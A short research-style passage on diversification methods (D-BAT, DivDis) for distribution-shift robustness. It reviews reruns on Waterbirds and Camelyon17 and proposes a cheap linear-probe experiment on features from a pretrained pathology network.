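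Benoit, Rubinstein and Daniels, each with colleagues, reran D-BAT and DivDis on versions of Waterbirds. DivDis beat ordinary training in worst-group accuracy in all three reruns, by 6 to 40 points, with the largest gain on the version with complete correlation. D-BAT beat ordinary training in two reruns but scored 18 points lower in the third, where Daniels and colleagues tuned every method without labels from the shifted domain. This is a reason to check which labels were used to set D-BAT's weight in any reported result, including the one on Camelyon17.

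The 2026 paper on transfer-calibrated inference found that ordinary networks still lose much of their accuracy at Camelyon17's unseen hospitals. But a network trained only on the benchmark's three training hospitals is now a weak baseline, because there are pathology networks pretrained on very large slide collections. We can't tell from the 2022 results whether diversification adds anything to these pretrained networks.

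Results from Teney and colleagues suggest that diversification will help less when a network is already accurate. Among the ten networks they diversified, the three with the highest ordinary accuracy gained 4.3 points on average, and the three with the lowest gained 9.3. The pattern is loose, because there were only ten networks and the least accurate one gained just 3.5 points. High accuracy also limits the possible gain. If an ordinary classifier on a pretrained pathology network reached 97% at the test hospital, diversification could add at most three points.

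The experiment would be quick to run because linear classifiers on frozen features take little computation to train. One would train a dozen ordinary classifiers, for instance with different amounts of regularisation, and a dozen diversified ones, all on the same features from the pretrained network. One would then use a few hundred labelled patches from the new hospital to choose the best classifier of each kind, and score those two on patches from other slides at that hospital. Separate slides matter because neighbouring patches share their staining and tissue, so scoring a classifier on patches near those used to choose it would overstate its accuracy.
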